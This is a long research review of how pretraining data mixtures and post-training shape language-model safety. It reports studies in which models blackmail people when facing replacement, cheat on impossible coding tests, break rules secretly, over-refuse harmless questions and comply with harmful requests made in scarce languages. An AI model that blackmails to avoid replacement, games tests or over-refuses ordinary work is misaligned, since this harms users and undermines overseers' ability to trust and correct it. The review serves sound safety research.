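### Why two kinds of removal had opposite effects

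Maini and colleagues found that training on only the safest text raised the attack success rate from 38.8% to 43.8%. Tice and colleagues, however, found that misalignment fell when they removed most discussion of AI. The two groups removed different kinds of undesirable text and tested different behaviour.

| | Removing discussion of AI | Keeping only the safest text |
|---|---|---|
| Text removed | Most text about AI, including harmless text | All text that scored above 0 for harm |
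| Text that remained | Harmful text on other subjects | Harmless text, including text about AI |
| Behaviour tested | Choosing between two actions in scenarios about deception and power | Complying with harmful requests |
| When tested | Before and after safety tuning | After safety tuning and mathematics training |
| Effect of removal | 45% to 31% before tuning, 34% to 28% after | 38.8% to 43.8% |

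In the deception scenarios, the question describes both actions, so a model needs little knowledge of harm to pick one. Its choice depends heavily on how it expects an AI to behave, and filtering out stories about treacherous machines removes one source of bad expectations. Refusing a harmful request is different because the model must first recognise that the request is harmful. Text about crime and abuse helps it do that, and Maini and colleagues' strictest filter removed such text.

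Both groups used the same two public collections of safety examples, along with other data. The two collections mostly teach refusals, and Maini and colleagues measured refusals. Removing harmful material from the pretraining data could therefore affect how firmly the model learned to refuse, and the difference appeared once the mathematics training had weakened those refusals. The safety tuning mostly didn't cover Tice and colleagues' scenarios, so more of the expectations from pretraining remained after it.

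The timing of the tests probably matters less, since misalignment rates in Tice and colleagues' models barely moved after further training on harmless data.

The evidence that training only on safe text is worse than training on raw text is also limited, since it comes from a single five-point difference. Sam and colleagues also found that safe-only pretraining gave the least safe base models, but they compared these with models whose training data included rewritten text and refusals, not with a model trained on raw web pages. Together, the two studies provide good evidence that adding explanations and refusals works better than removal alone, and weaker evidence that removal does harm.

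Giving each model the other's test would check this explanation. If it is right, the model trained without discussion of AI should refuse harmful requests about as reliably as an unfiltered model, because its training data still covers crime and abuse. The model trained only on the safest text should show little improvement on the deception scenarios, unless its filter also removed most of the stories about hostile AI.

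## The view that post-training decides how a model behaves

Maini and colleagues trained models on very different versions of the web, yet all of them refused nearly every harmful request straight after safety tuning. Supporters of this view consider that result typical. They accept that pretraining supplies a model's knowledge and skills. They argue that a base model can imitate both helpful and harmful behaviour, because any large, ordinary corpus contains both, and that post-training selects which one users see. If a tuned model still behaves badly, they think the likely cause is a gap in the tuning data, which is much easier to fix than the corpus.

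### How little tuning it takes

The idea goes back to the superficial alignment hypothesis, which Zhou, Liu and colleagues (2023) proposed in *LIMA*. It holds that a model learns almost all its knowledge and abilities in pretraining, and that tuning only teaches it which style or format to use with people. If that is right, a small set of examples should be enough for tuning. The researchers fine-tuned Meta's 65-billion-parameter LLaMA model on 1,000 prompts and answers (about 750,000 tokens), without RL. In 43% of cases, human raters judged its answers equal to or better than GPT-4's.

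Only 13 of the 1,000 examples showed the assistant declining all or part of a toxic or malicious request. The model answered 80% of the 30 sensitive test prompts safely, but only six of the ten with malicious intent. It failed more often when the intent was only implied.

In *Safety-Tuned LLaMAs*, Bianchi, Suzgun and colleagues (2023) measured how the effect grows with the number of safety examples. They took 20,000 general instructions and added between 100 and 2,000 harmful requests with safe answers, most of them refusals. Without the added examples, the smallest LLaMA model gave unsafe answers to 44 of the first 50 malicious instructions they checked. Harmfulness began to fall with 100 examples, and 500 to 1,000, or roughly 3% of the total, reduced it substantially. Scores on standard benchmarks hardly changed.

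The results were very similar for two sizes of LLaMA and for Falcon, a model from another developer with a different corpus. This is some evidence that the mixture matters little, although both corpora consist mostly of web text. Details of the tuning data, by contrast, did affect behavior. Models trained to refuse harmful questions ("How do I break into a house?") complied with harmful instructions ("Write a step-by-step guide") more often than models trained on the instructions themselves. With 2,000 safety examples, the model also responded badly to more than half of 50 harmless prompts that sounded dangerous, such as questions about killing weeds.

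Neither study tested whether the refusals last. If a few hundred examples can teach a model a behaviour, a similar number may be enough to remove it. The view in its simplest form therefore implies that whoever trains the model last decides how it behaves.

"Superficial" is a vague word, and critics have objected that performance on many tasks keeps improving with far more tuning than 1,000 examples. Vergara-Browne, Patil and colleagues (2026), in *Operationalising the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis via Task Complexity*, offer a precise version. For a task T, a target score δ and a model θ, they define

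C(T_δ | θ) = length of the shortest program that scores at least δ on T when it can use θ.

The length includes any examples, extra parameters or prompt that the program contains. Under the hypothesis, C(T_δ | θ) is small for many tasks that would need a very long program without the model. Nobody can compute the exact value, but the length of any working program is an upper limit. In experiments on mathematics, translation and following instructions, programs as small as 151 kilobytes were enough for strong performance on some tasks. Getting the best performance from a model that had only been pretrained often took programs of megabytes or gigabytes, and post-training reduced that size by several orders of magnitude.

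Under this definition, the hypothesis leaves open how much the data mixture affects the tuning needed for safety. Let T be safe behaviour, and let A and B be base models trained on different data mixtures. The tuning they need is then C(T_δ | θ_A) and C(T_δ | θ_B). Both amounts could be tiny compared with the corpus even if one is ten times the other. Vergara-Browne and colleagues did not test safety or vary the mixture, so their results don't show how large the difference is.

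### Good stories, bad stories and no stories

In March 2026, OpenAI tested whether stories about AI still affect a model after the kind of training that commercial reasoning models receive. It started with a base model the size of o4-mini, a small reasoning model it had released the year before. It trained one copy on 230,000 documents, about 340 million tokens, in which an AI makes the good choice. It trained a second copy on the same amount of text in which an AI makes the bad choice, and gave a third copy neither set. All the documents came from the synthetic set published by Tice and colleagues.

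Each copy then went through SFT and RL on mathematics, code and reasoning questions. OpenAI left out safety training to isolate the effect of the stories. The three finished models did about equally well on tests of science and programming. The researchers then compared the models' behaviour on three groups of tests, each less like the stories than the one before.

| Type of test | Good stories compared with bad stories | Either set of stories compared with none |
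|---|---|---|
| Multiple-choice questions about AI scenarios | Good stories did better | Good stories did better, bad stories did worse |
| Chat (seven tests) | Similar on five tests, each ahead on one | Equal or better on all seven |
| Acting as an agent | No significant difference on average | No significant difference on average |

On the multiple-choice questions, the models ranked in the order Tice and colleagues would predict, but the gaps between them were smaller. The gaps were smaller still on the textbook questions, which had no matching documents.

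The chat tests included real conversations that OpenAI selected because they tend to draw out deception. The model with good stories did better on a test of whether an AI facing replacement would resort to blackmail, but worse than the model with bad stories on a test of concern for people's long-term welfare. The agent tests checked for secret rule-breaking and for cheating on programming tasks that no honest solution could pass. The model with good stories scored best on two of the rule-breaking tests and worst on another.

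OpenAI guesses that both good and bad stories make AI misbehaviour more salient to the model, so that it picks up good behaviour more readily during RL. This would explain why bad stories helped in chat. Tice and colleagues gave a similar explanation when their model with bad examples throughout pretraining finished better than the unfiltered one. But the RL rewarded only correct answers, so it is unclear where the good behaviour would come from. OpenAI also suggests that the stories may have made the models better at noticing when they are being tested.

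The effect of the RL itself is the result that best supports this view. The RL had no safety content, yet scores on every chat test except blackmail rose as it went on. Outside the multiple-choice questions, this rise was larger than any effect of the 340 million tokens of stories about how an AI should act.

The experiment is still a weak test of the data mixture. It used one set of documents, inserted at one point, with no ordinary text mixed in. OpenAI notes that inserting the documents earlier or using different ones might work better. The experiment also included no safety tuning, so it cannot show whether good safety tuning removes differences between base models, as this view holds. The stories may never have influenced how the model acts as an agent, in which case there was no effect for post-training to remove.

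Baines and colleagues provide clearer evidence that later training can override what a model learned from earlier documents. In their trading game, a model that had learned a charter of fair dealing largely stopped following it when 2% of the fine-tuning examples favoured profit. They also varied the number of midtraining tokens, up to a billion, in models with 12 to 110 billion parameters. Changing the fine-tuning examples affected behaviour more than even large changes in the amount of midtraining.

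The post-training method also mattered. When Baines and colleagues fine-tuned a 26-billion-parameter model on example answers that fitted both motives, the charter documents raised charter-following by 34%. When they used RL on the same kind of task, without letting the model reason first, the increase was only 8%. A version that reasoned first sometimes quoted the charter word for word but still chose the profitable crew.

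### Which part of post-training?

If post-training decides how a model behaves, developers need to know which stage of it to work on. Google DeepMind's interpretability team trained the base versions of Gemini 3.1 Pro and Gemini 3 Flash with supervised fine-tuning alone, then compared them with the production versions, which had also been through reinforcement learning. The tests covered ethical dilemmas, harmful requests, harmless requests that look harmful, and a programming task where the model could cheat. The team also ran 50,000 anonymised user prompts through the models and checked the answers for unwanted behaviour.

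The SFT-only models behaved much like the production models throughout, which the team had not expected. RL therefore does not seem to cause most of the safety-relevant traits in these two models. The team does not extend this claim to other model families, and the results from Baines and colleagues suggest that it is right to be careful.

This comparison rules out RL as the direct source of a trait that appears in both the SFT-only and production models. The two models share a base model and SFT data, so the trait could come from either pretraining or SFT. RL may still have an indirect influence, since the answers in SFT data often come from an earlier model that was trained with RL.

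*Value Drifts* (2025) reports a similar pattern for the values that models express. SFT moved these values towards those in its examples, and preference training on widely used datasets then barely changed them. The preferred and rejected answers in those datasets express much the same values, so the model can learn little about values from comparing them. When the researchers built pairs with a wide gap in values, preference training could override the values SFT had set.

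### Removing examples and replacing them

If SFT is responsible for an unwanted trait, the obvious remedy is to delete the examples that show it. Google DeepMind found that this often fails, and ran a further set of experiments to find out why. The team studied three traits of Gemini 3 Flash after SFT:

- In a contrived scenario, it sometimes resorts to blackmail.
- It sometimes doubts that the year is really 2026.
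- It expresses distress when a user keeps telling it that it is wrong.

The researchers took 10,000 prompts from Olmo 3's SFT data and trained the Gemini base model on them several times, changing only which model had written the answers. The blackmail and the confusion about dates persisted with answers from Gemini 3.1 Pro, but largely went away with Olmo's original answers or with answers from two Chinese models. The difference must therefore come from the answers.

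The team then looked for the answers responsible. About 7% of the prompts had answers that mentioned a date, and about 5% had answers in which the model played a role. Replacing Gemini's answers to the date prompts with Olmo's removed the date confusion, and doing the same for the role-play prompts removed the blackmail. Deleting those prompts instead had almost no effect. Similar behaviour apparently carried over from the remaining Gemini answers, although the team could not identify how. They may still imply the same kind of assistant, or contain milder versions of the trait that are hard to detect.

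These experiments trace two traits to post-training, as the view predicts, but distress fits the view less well. Distress fell when the prompts changed, regardless of who wrote the answers, and the Gemini base model still showed clearly more of it than the Olmo base model after identical SFT. This suggests that the two base models differ, but does not show which part of their pretraining is responsible.

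The failure of deletion in post-training also resembles a result from pretraining, where removing harmful text did less to improve refusals than adding explanations and refusals. In both stages, when data is missing, the model seems to generalise from whatever related text remains, so it helps to add examples of the right behaviour.

### Better tuning instead of a better corpus

Some of the failures that researchers attribute to pretraining become much less common with better fine-tuning data. Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4 took the harmful option in 22% of cases across three test scenarios where it could blackmail someone, sabotage research or frame someone for a crime. In *Teaching Claude Why*, Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned it on about 10,000 similar scenarios in which the assistant behaved well, which lowered the rate only to 15%. When the answers in the training data also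 explained the ethical reasons for the choice, the rate fell to about 3%.

A different dataset of only 3 million tokens gave the same improvement as a set of test-like scenarios 28 times larger. It contained conversations in which the user, rather than the assistant, faces an ethical dilemma and asks for advice. The resulting model also did better on a broader assessment of its behaviour. Most of the benefit depended on having a model rewrite each answer to fit Anthropic's written principles, and without that step the rate was 19%. Two tuning sets of the same size can therefore produce very different results, so an experiment that uses mediocre tuning data may overstate how much the pretraining corpus matters.

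RL can also have broad effects when it targets good behaviour directly. Jagadeesh, Arora and colleagues (2026), in *Reinforcement learning towards broadly and persistently beneficial models*, mixed a small share of conversations about traits such as honesty and openness to correction into ordinary RL. They did not first prepare the model by training it on documents. Their model did better on 44 of 53 tests of deception, cheating, harmful advice and similar behaviour than a model given the same amount of RL without these conversations. Training on health conversations alone improved honesty and reduced cheating in other fields.

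Jagadeesh and colleagues' model was also less damaged by fine-tuning on bad medical advice, and the damage spread much less to other subjects. The good examples in Tice and colleagues' pretraining data gave no such protection. This is evidence in favour of post-training, but it is tentative because the comparison model in this part of the study had not been through any RL. Jagadeesh and colleagues acknowledge that ordinary RL might account for some of the protection.

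Both studies show that post-training can greatly change how a given base model behaves. Neither study compared base models trained on different data mixtures, so they do not show that post-training would work equally well on any base model.

### Where tuning leaves a gap

Kutasov and colleagues still think pretraining matters. In their view, Claude resorted to blackmail because nearly all of its safety training was ordinary chat, so when it had to act on its own with software tools, it fell back on what pretraining had taught it about AIs in dramatic stories. As evidence, they report that Claude behaved worse when the scenario gave the AI another name, which presumably weakened the link to its safety training.

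They then trained base models on documents about Anthropic's principles and on stories about admirable AIs. Training on a large, carefully made set reduced the blackmail rate from 65% to 19%. In a separate experiment, the benefit of the documents lasted through RL aimed at harmlessness, and the models kept improving. Anthropic similarly found that training on documents explaining the intended rules before fine-tuning reduced such behaviour more than fine-tuning alone.

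These findings seem to conflict with OpenAI's, but the experiments differed. Anthropic's documents described a particular assistant and its reasons, while OpenAI's showed many unrelated AIs making one choice each. Anthropic's RL also rewarded harmless behaviour, so the documents and the later training encouraged similar behaviour, whereas OpenAI's RL rewarded only correct answers. Documents may need later training that builds on them, as Minder and colleagues found with their first-person comments.

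The Gemini comparison did not show whether a trait comes from the base model or from SFT. One way to find out is to swap the SFT data between base models. Itzhak, Belinkov and Stanovsky (2025) did this in *Planted in Pretraining, Swayed by Finetuning* with two open models, OLMo-7B and T5-11B. They trained each model on its own instruction data and on the other's, using three random seeds for each pairing. They measured 32 cognitive biases, such as preferring a treatment with a "90% survival rate" to one with a "10% mortality rate".

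Models with the same base had more similar patterns of bias than models with the same instruction data, which suggests that SFT did not determine the biases. Versions of Llama 2 and Mistral that other people had fine-tuned on two shared datasets supported the same conclusion. This is good evidence that some traits survive a complete change of tuning data. But neither instruction dataset was designed to reduce cognitive biases, so the result is compatible with a moderate form of the view, that post-training decides whatever it directly addresses. The base models also differ in both design and corpora, so it is hard to attribute the biases to the pretraining data alone.

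### What reinforcement learning has to work with

RL can only reinforce answers that a model already produces at least occasionally. Olmo 3's RL, for example, compares each answer's score with the average for its group of eight. If all eight are unsafe and score 0, none is above the average, and the model learns nothing from that prompt. If one is safe and scores 1, the average is 0.125 and the safe answer gets a weight of +0.875. How often the model gives safe answers before RL therefore affects how much RL can teach it.

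Zhao, Pehlevan and colleagues (2025), in *Echo Chamber*, studied this dependence with mathematics problems. They trained models with 150 million and one billion parameters from scratch, so they knew everything in the pretraining data. The mixtures included up to three collections of solved problems, each with a recognisable format. The solutions in TinyGSM and OpenMathInstruct1 are written in code, each in a different style, and those in OpenMathInstruct2 are written in words. The researchers then applied RL directly to the base models, rewarding only correct answers.

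In nearly every run, the model quickly settled on one of the formats in its pretraining data and dropped the others. This was usually the format that had given the most correct answers. Before RL, one small model trained on TinyGSM and four passes over OpenMathInstruct1 wrote 62% of its answers in the OpenMathInstruct1 style and 28% in the TinyGSM style. RL switched it almost entirely to the TinyGSM style, and its accuracy rose.

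Another model was pretrained with eight passes over OpenMathInstruct1 instead of four. Before RL, it used a similar balance of formats, and its TinyGSM-style answers were again more accurate. But the same RL made it answer almost entirely in the OpenMathInstruct1 style, and its accuracy fell. The change in the data mixture barely affected the base model's answers, but it reversed the outcome of identical post-training.

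RL also did not close the gaps that the mixtures had created. On a set of harder problems, a one-billion-parameter model pretrained on only one of the three collections, TinyGSM, improved from 4.8% to 9.6%, while one pretrained on all three improved from 33.4% to 43.8%. The gap between them grew from about 29 points to 34.

It is unclear how far this applies to safety. The models were small and trained on a narrow range of mathematical data, and the researchers skipped the SFT that normally comes before RL. SFT can teach a model to refuse even if its pretraining data contained few refusals, and Bianchi and colleagues did this with only a few hundred examples. Model size also affected which format the model tended to use, so a developer could not assume that the best mixture in a small trial would also be best for a larger model.

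### Equal scores, unequal models

Lu and colleagues did include SFT and measure refusals. They made six copies of a partly trained one-billion-parameter model and finished pretraining each copy on 500 million tokens from a different source. After identical SFT, the copies scored within about one point of each other on refusals, instruction-following and general ability. Taken alone, these scores suggest that post-training removed the effect of the data.

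The researchers then gave all six copies the same DPO, which had no harmful purpose, on 60,000 pairs of general answers. The refusal rate fell by 32 percentage points in the copy whose pretraining ended with ordinary web text, and by 24 in the copy whose pretraining ended with harmful scenarios and critiques. The gap was largest on harmful requests from a test that contrasts them with similar-sounding harmless ones, where the rates fell by 52 and 36 points. These two copies also differed when the researchers replaced DPO with RL on a simple arithmetic task. The other sources, including text about norms and values, gave little or no protection.

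This seriously challenges the claim that the mixture stops mattering once a model is well tuned, because copies that scored equally after SFT differed in how well their refusals survived further training. But even the more durable copy lost many of its refusals after an ordinary round of DPO, so the later training still had the larger effect. The protection also almost disappeared when the 500 million tokens made up only a few hundredths of a percent of the model's earlier training.

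Li, Tang and colleagues found a similar difference with their safety verdicts. Models that had learned to write verdicts only in post-training kept the habit through harmless fine-tuning about as well as models that had learned it in both pretraining and post-training. When trained on harmful examples, the models that had learned it only in post-training lost it quickly, while the others kept it longer.

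## Whether leaning on a narrow or biased source makes safety tuning harder

Chen, Miao and colleagues warned that overusing "narrow or biased sources" may complicate safety alignment. Narrowness and bias are different faults, and much of the evidence that seems to support the warning concerns a third, harmful content.

### Three kinds of skew

The formula for a data mixture, p(x) = Σ w_i p_i(x), helps to separate these faults. Here w_i is the weight of domain i, and p_i(x) is the distribution of texts drawn from it. A corpus is narrow when a few domains have most of the weight. It is biased when the texts drawn from a domain are a slanted sample of what that domain contains. It is harmful when many of its texts are bad in themselves, such as abuse or instructions for making a weapon, whichever domain they come from.

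A corpus can be narrow, biased or toxic without having the other two faults. A corpus of mathematical web pages is narrow, but it has little political slant and contains almost no insults. A corpus with the usual share of news is biased if all of that news comes from right-leaning outlets, even with every hateful article removed. A web crawl without a toxicity filter is broad but contains plenty of harmful text. The 4chan posts that Li, Chen and colleagues added to their corpus have all three faults, so that experiment cannot show which of them mattered.

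Narrowness also depends on how finely one divides the corpus. A common measure is the effective number of domains, 1 / Σ w_i², which equals 5 for five equal domains and 1 for a single domain. Dolma 3 scores only about 1.7 because web pages make up 76% of the mix, even though those pages cover almost every subject. A corpus can also cover many subjects but few languages, and the claim that narrow data makes safety tuning harder is best supported for narrowness of language.

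### Languages that a corpus barely covers

In *The Language Barrier*, Shen, Tan and colleagues (2024) translated malicious English prompts into nine languages with plenty of available text, such as Spanish and Chinese, and nine with little, such as Hausa and Maori. They gave the prompts to GPT-4 and sorted the answers into harmful, harmless and irrelevant. Of the relevant answers, 0% to 2% were harmful in the languages with plenty of text, compared with 25% to 38% in those with little.

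Leaving irrelevant answers out of the calculation makes the scarce languages look somewhat worse. In Kamba, a language of Kenya, 35% of the answers were irrelevant and 28% of the rest were harmful, so about 18% of all prompts got a harmful answer. That is still far above the rate in any well-covered language.

OpenAI has not published GPT-4's training data, so this test cannot separate the effect of pretraining from that of tuning. Shen and colleagues therefore tuned a base model, the seven-billion-parameter Llama 2. They translated a public dataset about helpful and harmless answers into several languages, balanced the amounts across languages, and used it for SFT and then RL. The table gives the average share of relevant answers that were harmful, in five well-covered and five scarce languages. The last row shows results for Meta's own chat version of Llama 2, whose tuning data Meta has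 not described in detail.

| Model | Well-covered languages | Scarce languages |
|---|---|---|
| Base model | 77.4% | 80.4% |
| After SFT | 57.4% | 70.6% |
| After SFT and RL | 66.0% | 78.0% |
| Meta's chat model | 35.6% | 57.0% |

The base model was about equally harmful in well-covered and scarce languages. The same SFT then lowered the harmfulness rate by 20.0 points in the well-covered languages but by only 9.8 points in the scarce ones. Since the two groups had similar starting points and similar amounts of tuning, this is close to the plainest meaning of "harder to align".

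RL undid part of the gain from SFT, and Shen and colleagues traced the problem to the reward model, which scores answers during RL. Developers usually build a reward model by training a language model on pairs of better and worse answers. This one picked the better answer 63.3% of the time in well-covered languages but 49.4% of the time, about chance, in languages with little data, such as Hausa and Igbo. RL in those languages was therefore reinforcing answers more or less at random.

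More tuning data in the scarce languages may not be enough to fix this. When Shen and colleagues ran SFT in one language at a time, training in a scarce language helped neither the scarce nor the well-covered languages, and training in a well-covered language helped only the well-covered ones. They conclude that the cause is probably pretraining, where the model saw too little text in the scarce languages.

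Their one direct test of that explanation is less convincing. They applied the same SFT to ALMA, a version of Llama 2 with further pretraining on text in many languages. Its harmful rate was 68.2% in scarce languages, compared with 70.6% for ordinary Llama 2. But the rate also fell by 2.4 points in well-covered languages, from 57.4% to 55.0%, so the gap between the groups stayed at 13.2 points. If a shortage of text caused the gap, extra text should have narrowed it, unless ALMA's training included too little of these five languages to matter.

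Translation may also explain some of the gap. The same small translation model produced the tuning data, the test prompts and the English versions of the answers, and such models tend to be worst in languages with the least text. The Hausa tuning data probably matched the Spanish data in amount but not in quality. Shen and colleagues acknowledge that translation adds noise, and they had no budget for a thorough human check.

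*All Languages Matter* (2023) reports a similar pattern in four widely used models, which were all safer in English than in any other language tested. Meta's Llama 2 chat model was less safe in English than Vicuna, a chat model built on the original Llama, but safer in the other languages. The paper credits Llama 2's stronger base model, although the two chat models were also tuned differently.

All these models date from 2023 or earlier, so the rates are a poor guide to the size of the gap today. The evidence also concerns safety in languages that are scarce in a corpus, and gives no reason to think that a shortage of Hausa makes refusals harder to teach in English. The gap still matters to English-speaking developers, because attackers can write in those languages.

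### Partisan news and forums

A corpus can contain plenty of text on a subject and still present only one side of it. In *From Pretraining Data to Language Models to Downstream Tasks*, Feng, Park and colleagues (2023) tested the effect of political slant with six corpora of about the same size. Three came from news outlets and three from Reddit, and each set had one left-leaning, one centrist and one right-leaning corpus. The researchers used a classifier to remove text that was likely to be hateful, so the experiment mostly tests bias in text that isn't harmful. They then continued pretraining GPT-2 and RoBERTa, a model that learns by predicting hidden words, on each corpus.

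A questionnaire of 62 statements measured each model's politics, giving a social and an economic score from −10 to 10. Training on left-leaning Reddit posts moved RoBERTa's social score from 2.97 (conservative) to −3.03 (liberal). Most shifts were much smaller. On average, Reddit text changed RoBERTa's social score by 1.60 points and news changed it by 0.64. Training on more partisan text, or for more passes, did not push the model to either extreme.

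The researchers then trained the original RoBERTa and four partisan versions to detect hate speech and misinformation, using the same labelled examples and settings for all five. Any systematic difference between the resulting classifiers therefore comes from the partisan text.

Overall accuracy at detecting hate speech barely changed, ranging from 88.3% to 88.8% on one dataset. Accuracy at detecting misinformation fell from 88.8% for the original model to 86.0% for the one trained on right-leaning Reddit posts. The differences were clearer for hate speech against particular groups. The model trained on left-leaning news scored 89.9% on hate speech against Black people, compared with 88.0% for the one trained on right-leaning Reddit posts. On hate speech against white people, the right-leaning Reddit model scored higher, at 86.9% compared with 86.2%. Models trained on left- or right-leaning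 text were also less likely to flag misinformation from outlets with the same political leaning.

These differences were small but persisted through fine-tuning on tens of thousands of labelled examples. Removing hateful text evidently did not remove the slant. Feng and colleagues suggest combining models with different leanings, which raised accuracy on misinformation to 90.9%, compared with 88.6% for the best single partisan model. But combining models usually helps whatever their politics, so the gain may have little to do with the balance of views.

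The study does not measure safety tuning, because none of these classifiers learned to refuse requests. Its findings could still be relevant, since reward models and safety filters are often classifiers built on a pretrained model. Although Feng and colleagues did not test this, a reward model built on a biased pretrained model might penalize insults to one group less than insults to another, and RL would then pass that bias on to the assistant.

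Other studies of classifiers reached different conclusions about how much the pretrained model matters. *On Transferability of Bias Mitigation Effects in Language Model Fine-Tuning* (2020) describes reducing a model's bias on one task, then replacing its final layer and fine-tuning it on another task without further correction. The reduction in bias carried over to the second task in experiments that included detecting hate speech and predicting occupations from short biographies. In *Upstream Mitigation Is Not All You Need* (2022), Steed and colleagues found that reducing bias in the pretrained model did little to reduce bias in the fine-tuned classifiers, and that the fine-tuning data explained more of their bias.

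Feng and colleagues' results are compatible with this. A slanted corpus shifted accuracy by only a point or two for most targets, so the labelled examples could well matter more. A developer with a biased classifier would probably do better to check those examples before changing the corpus.

### Old books and newspapers

Developers who want to avoid copyright disputes can train on public-domain text, most of which is very old. *Toxicity of the Commons* (Arnett, Jones and colleagues, 2024) examines Common Corpus, a large public-domain collection made up mainly of 18th- and 19th-century books and periodicals. Such a corpus is heavily biased toward the attitudes of past centuries.

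The researchers took two million passages from 13 parts of the collection, in nine languages. A language model rated each passage from 0 to 3 for violence and for four kinds of prejudice (race or origin, gender or sexuality, religion, and disability). Violence was by far the most common problem. For each kind of prejudice, generally fewer than 5% of passages scored above 0. These figures may understate the problem, because the instructions set a high bar for toxicity and the researchers checked the ratings against human judgements of only 15 passages.

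Filters designed for the modern web do badly on this material. One that Arnett and colleagues tried gave higher toxicity scores to text with many capital letters and to words such as "fear" and "army". A blocklist would have made similar mistakes, because in one set of old newspapers, a word that such lists treat as an insult always referred to female dogs or other animals.

Public-domain text is scarce, so the researchers wanted to discard as little as possible. They added a content warning to mildly toxic passages and had a language model rewrite the worst ones, much as Maini and colleagues did with web pages. To find these passages quickly, they trained a small classifier that rates 100,000 passages in 5 minutes, compared with almost three and a half hours for a large model. They did not train a language model on the treated corpus, so it is unknown whether the treatment makes later safety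 tuning easier.

Rating passages one at a time also cannot detect bias that comes from the collection as a whole. A report of an election in which only men voted may contain no prejudice, but a model trained on thousands of such reports could still learn to assume that voters are men. Safety tuning that trains the model to refuse abusive requests would do little to correct that assumption.

### Specialist models and the order of training

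Developers build models for medicine, science or programming in two ways. Some train a base model on specialist text and then tune it for safety, which can show whether narrow data makes tuning harder. Others start with a general model that already has safety tuning and train it on specialist text. If that model becomes less safe, it has lost some of its earlier safety tuning, which doesn't show how easily a specialist base model would learn to refuse. Most published comparisons test the second method or mix the two.

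Han, Kumar and colleagues (2024) wrote 1,800 harmful medical requests for *MedSafetyBench*. The requests break the American Medical Association's ethical principles, for example by asking how to alter a patient's record to hide a mistake. They used half of them to test four families of medical models, scoring each answer from 1 for a full refusal to 5 for full compliance. The medical models complied more readily than Meta's Llama 2 chat models. But Meta had tuned its chat models for safety, and as far as Han and colleagues knew, nobody had done so for the medical models, so the missing tuning could explain the whole gap.

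Han and colleagues then fine-tuned several of the medical models on 900 examples of refusals to medical requests, and the models became clearly safer without losing medical skill. Training on 900 general safety examples also made them safer on medical requests. A small amount of safety tuning evidently still worked despite the medical specialisation. But Han and colleagues did not give the same examples to comparable general models, so the medical models may still have needed more tuning than a general model would.

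*SoSBench* (Jiang, Ma and colleagues, 2025) tested models on 3,000 hazardous requests in six scientific fields. Six specialist models broke the safety policy in 59% to 92% of their answers. Several general open-weight models were no safer, including Gemma 3 (80%) and DeepSeek-V3 (80%). The specialists were not consistently least safe in their own subject. ChemDFM, a chemistry model, was safer on chemistry than on any other field, although many general models were also relatively safe there.

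Jiang and colleagues suggest two causes for the specialist models' poor scores. Further training on specialist text may have eroded earlier safety tuning, or developers who started from a base model may have added too little safety tuning of their own. Either could be true even if specialist text does not make a model harder to tune. They did not pair each specialist with the general model it came from, so their comparison cannot separate the two causes.

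A larger study, *Benchmarking the Safety of Large Language Models for Robotic Health Attendant Control* (Nakao and Takemoto, 2026), did use such pairs, comparing 14 medical models with their general counterparts. It gave the models 270 harmful instructions for a simulated hospital robot, such as ignoring an emergency alarm. Seven of the 14 medical models broke medical ethics less often than their counterparts. On average, the medical models did so 3.4 percentage points less often, a difference that could easily be chance.

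That average combines opposite effects. The UltraMedical models were safer than their counterparts, while the Meditron3, OpenBioLLM and Aloe models were less safe. Google's MedGemma was less safe than its counterpart at four billion parameters and safer at 27 billion. The developers' methods therefore seem to matter more than the medical subject. Medical training also had limited room to make models less safe, because most of the 14 build on Llama models, which broke the rules in 81% of cases on average.

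There is better evidence that specialist training can weaken existing safety tuning. Minder and colleagues trained their finished models on educational chemistry text, and all of them became easier to attack, whatever their pretraining data. Mixing 5% safety data into the chemistry training restored their resistance. *Mapping Post-Training Forgetting in Language Models at Scale* (Harmon, Hochlehnert and colleagues, 2026) cites a 2024 study by Li and Lee, which found that continued pretraining of aligned models damaged both their abilities and their alignment.

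Some of this damage can be repaired without retraining. *ALIGNBEAM* (2026) describes a method that blends a small, well-aligned model's token probabilities into a specialist model's as the specialist begins its answer. This made three specialist models with eroded safety much more resistant to adversarial prompts, with little loss of accuracy. The method targets the opening words on the premise that safety tuning mostly affects how an answer begins. If that is right, specialist training may do much of its damage there too, and developers may have less to repair than the attack rates suggest.

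In Harmon and colleagues' own experiments, the narrow data comes before the tuning instead of after it. They studied versions of the Qwen2.5 base models that had been further pretrained on large amounts of code or mathematics. They counted the questions a model answered correctly before this training and wrongly afterwards, correcting for lucky guesses. The losses were low to moderate, and smaller in larger models. The specialist models also followed instructions less well. For example, a coding model asked who was president of the United States might answer and then go on to write code.

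If a narrow corpus weakens instruction-following, it could plausibly also make safety tuning harder. But Harmon and colleagues found that ordinary instruction tuning produced much the same pattern of gains and losses in the Qwen coding models as in the general ones. That counts against code-heavy base models being generally resistant to tuning. However, they measured knowledge and reasoning rather than refusals, and a model can improve at mathematics without becoming safer.

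### The closest controlled test

Lu and colleagues come closest to testing narrow data directly, because each of their six copies of a model finished pretraining on a single source. Two sources were general web text with different filters. The others were mathematical web pages, synthetic educational text, writing about norms and values, and harmful scenarios with critiques.

The copy trained on mathematical text is the clearest example of narrow data without obvious bias or harm. After SFT, it refused about as well as the other copies. DPO then weakened those refusals, and mathematical text protected against this no better than ordinary web text did. Synthetic educational text gave some protection compared with web text, but the effect was strong on one test of harmful requests and weak on another.

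The harmful scenarios, with their critiques, gave the most consistent protection. A source's subject may therefore be a poor guide to its effect on tuning, since how the source treats that subject can matter more.

However, a burst of 500 million tokens, about 1% of the model's training up to that point, is only a mild form of narrowness. Making code 60% of the whole corpus changes what the model learns from the start, and could have a much larger effect. The test also measured refusal by checking for stock phrases, such as "I cannot", near the start of an answer. A separate classifier agreed with this method on 97% to 99% of answers, so phrase matching probably didn't distort the comparison.

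Longpre and colleagues removed whole domains from the pretraining data but did no safety tuning afterwards. Li, Chen and colleagues varied the share of one source and then applied DPO, but they tested only 4chan.

### The experiment that would settle it

There seems to be no published experiment that varies the domain weights of a whole pretraining corpus and then gives every model identical safety tuning. It would not be hard to design. Researchers could train otherwise identical models on four corpora of the same size, each of which changes one thing:

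| Corpus | Domain weights | Text within each domain |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | Usual shares | Representative sample |
| Narrow | Code raised to 60% | Representative sample |
| Biased | Usual shares | News and forums from one political side |
| Harmful | Usual shares | A tenth of the web text replaced with abusive text |

The narrow corpus would need enough distinct code to avoid extra repetition, and each corpus would need about three training runs from different random starting points.

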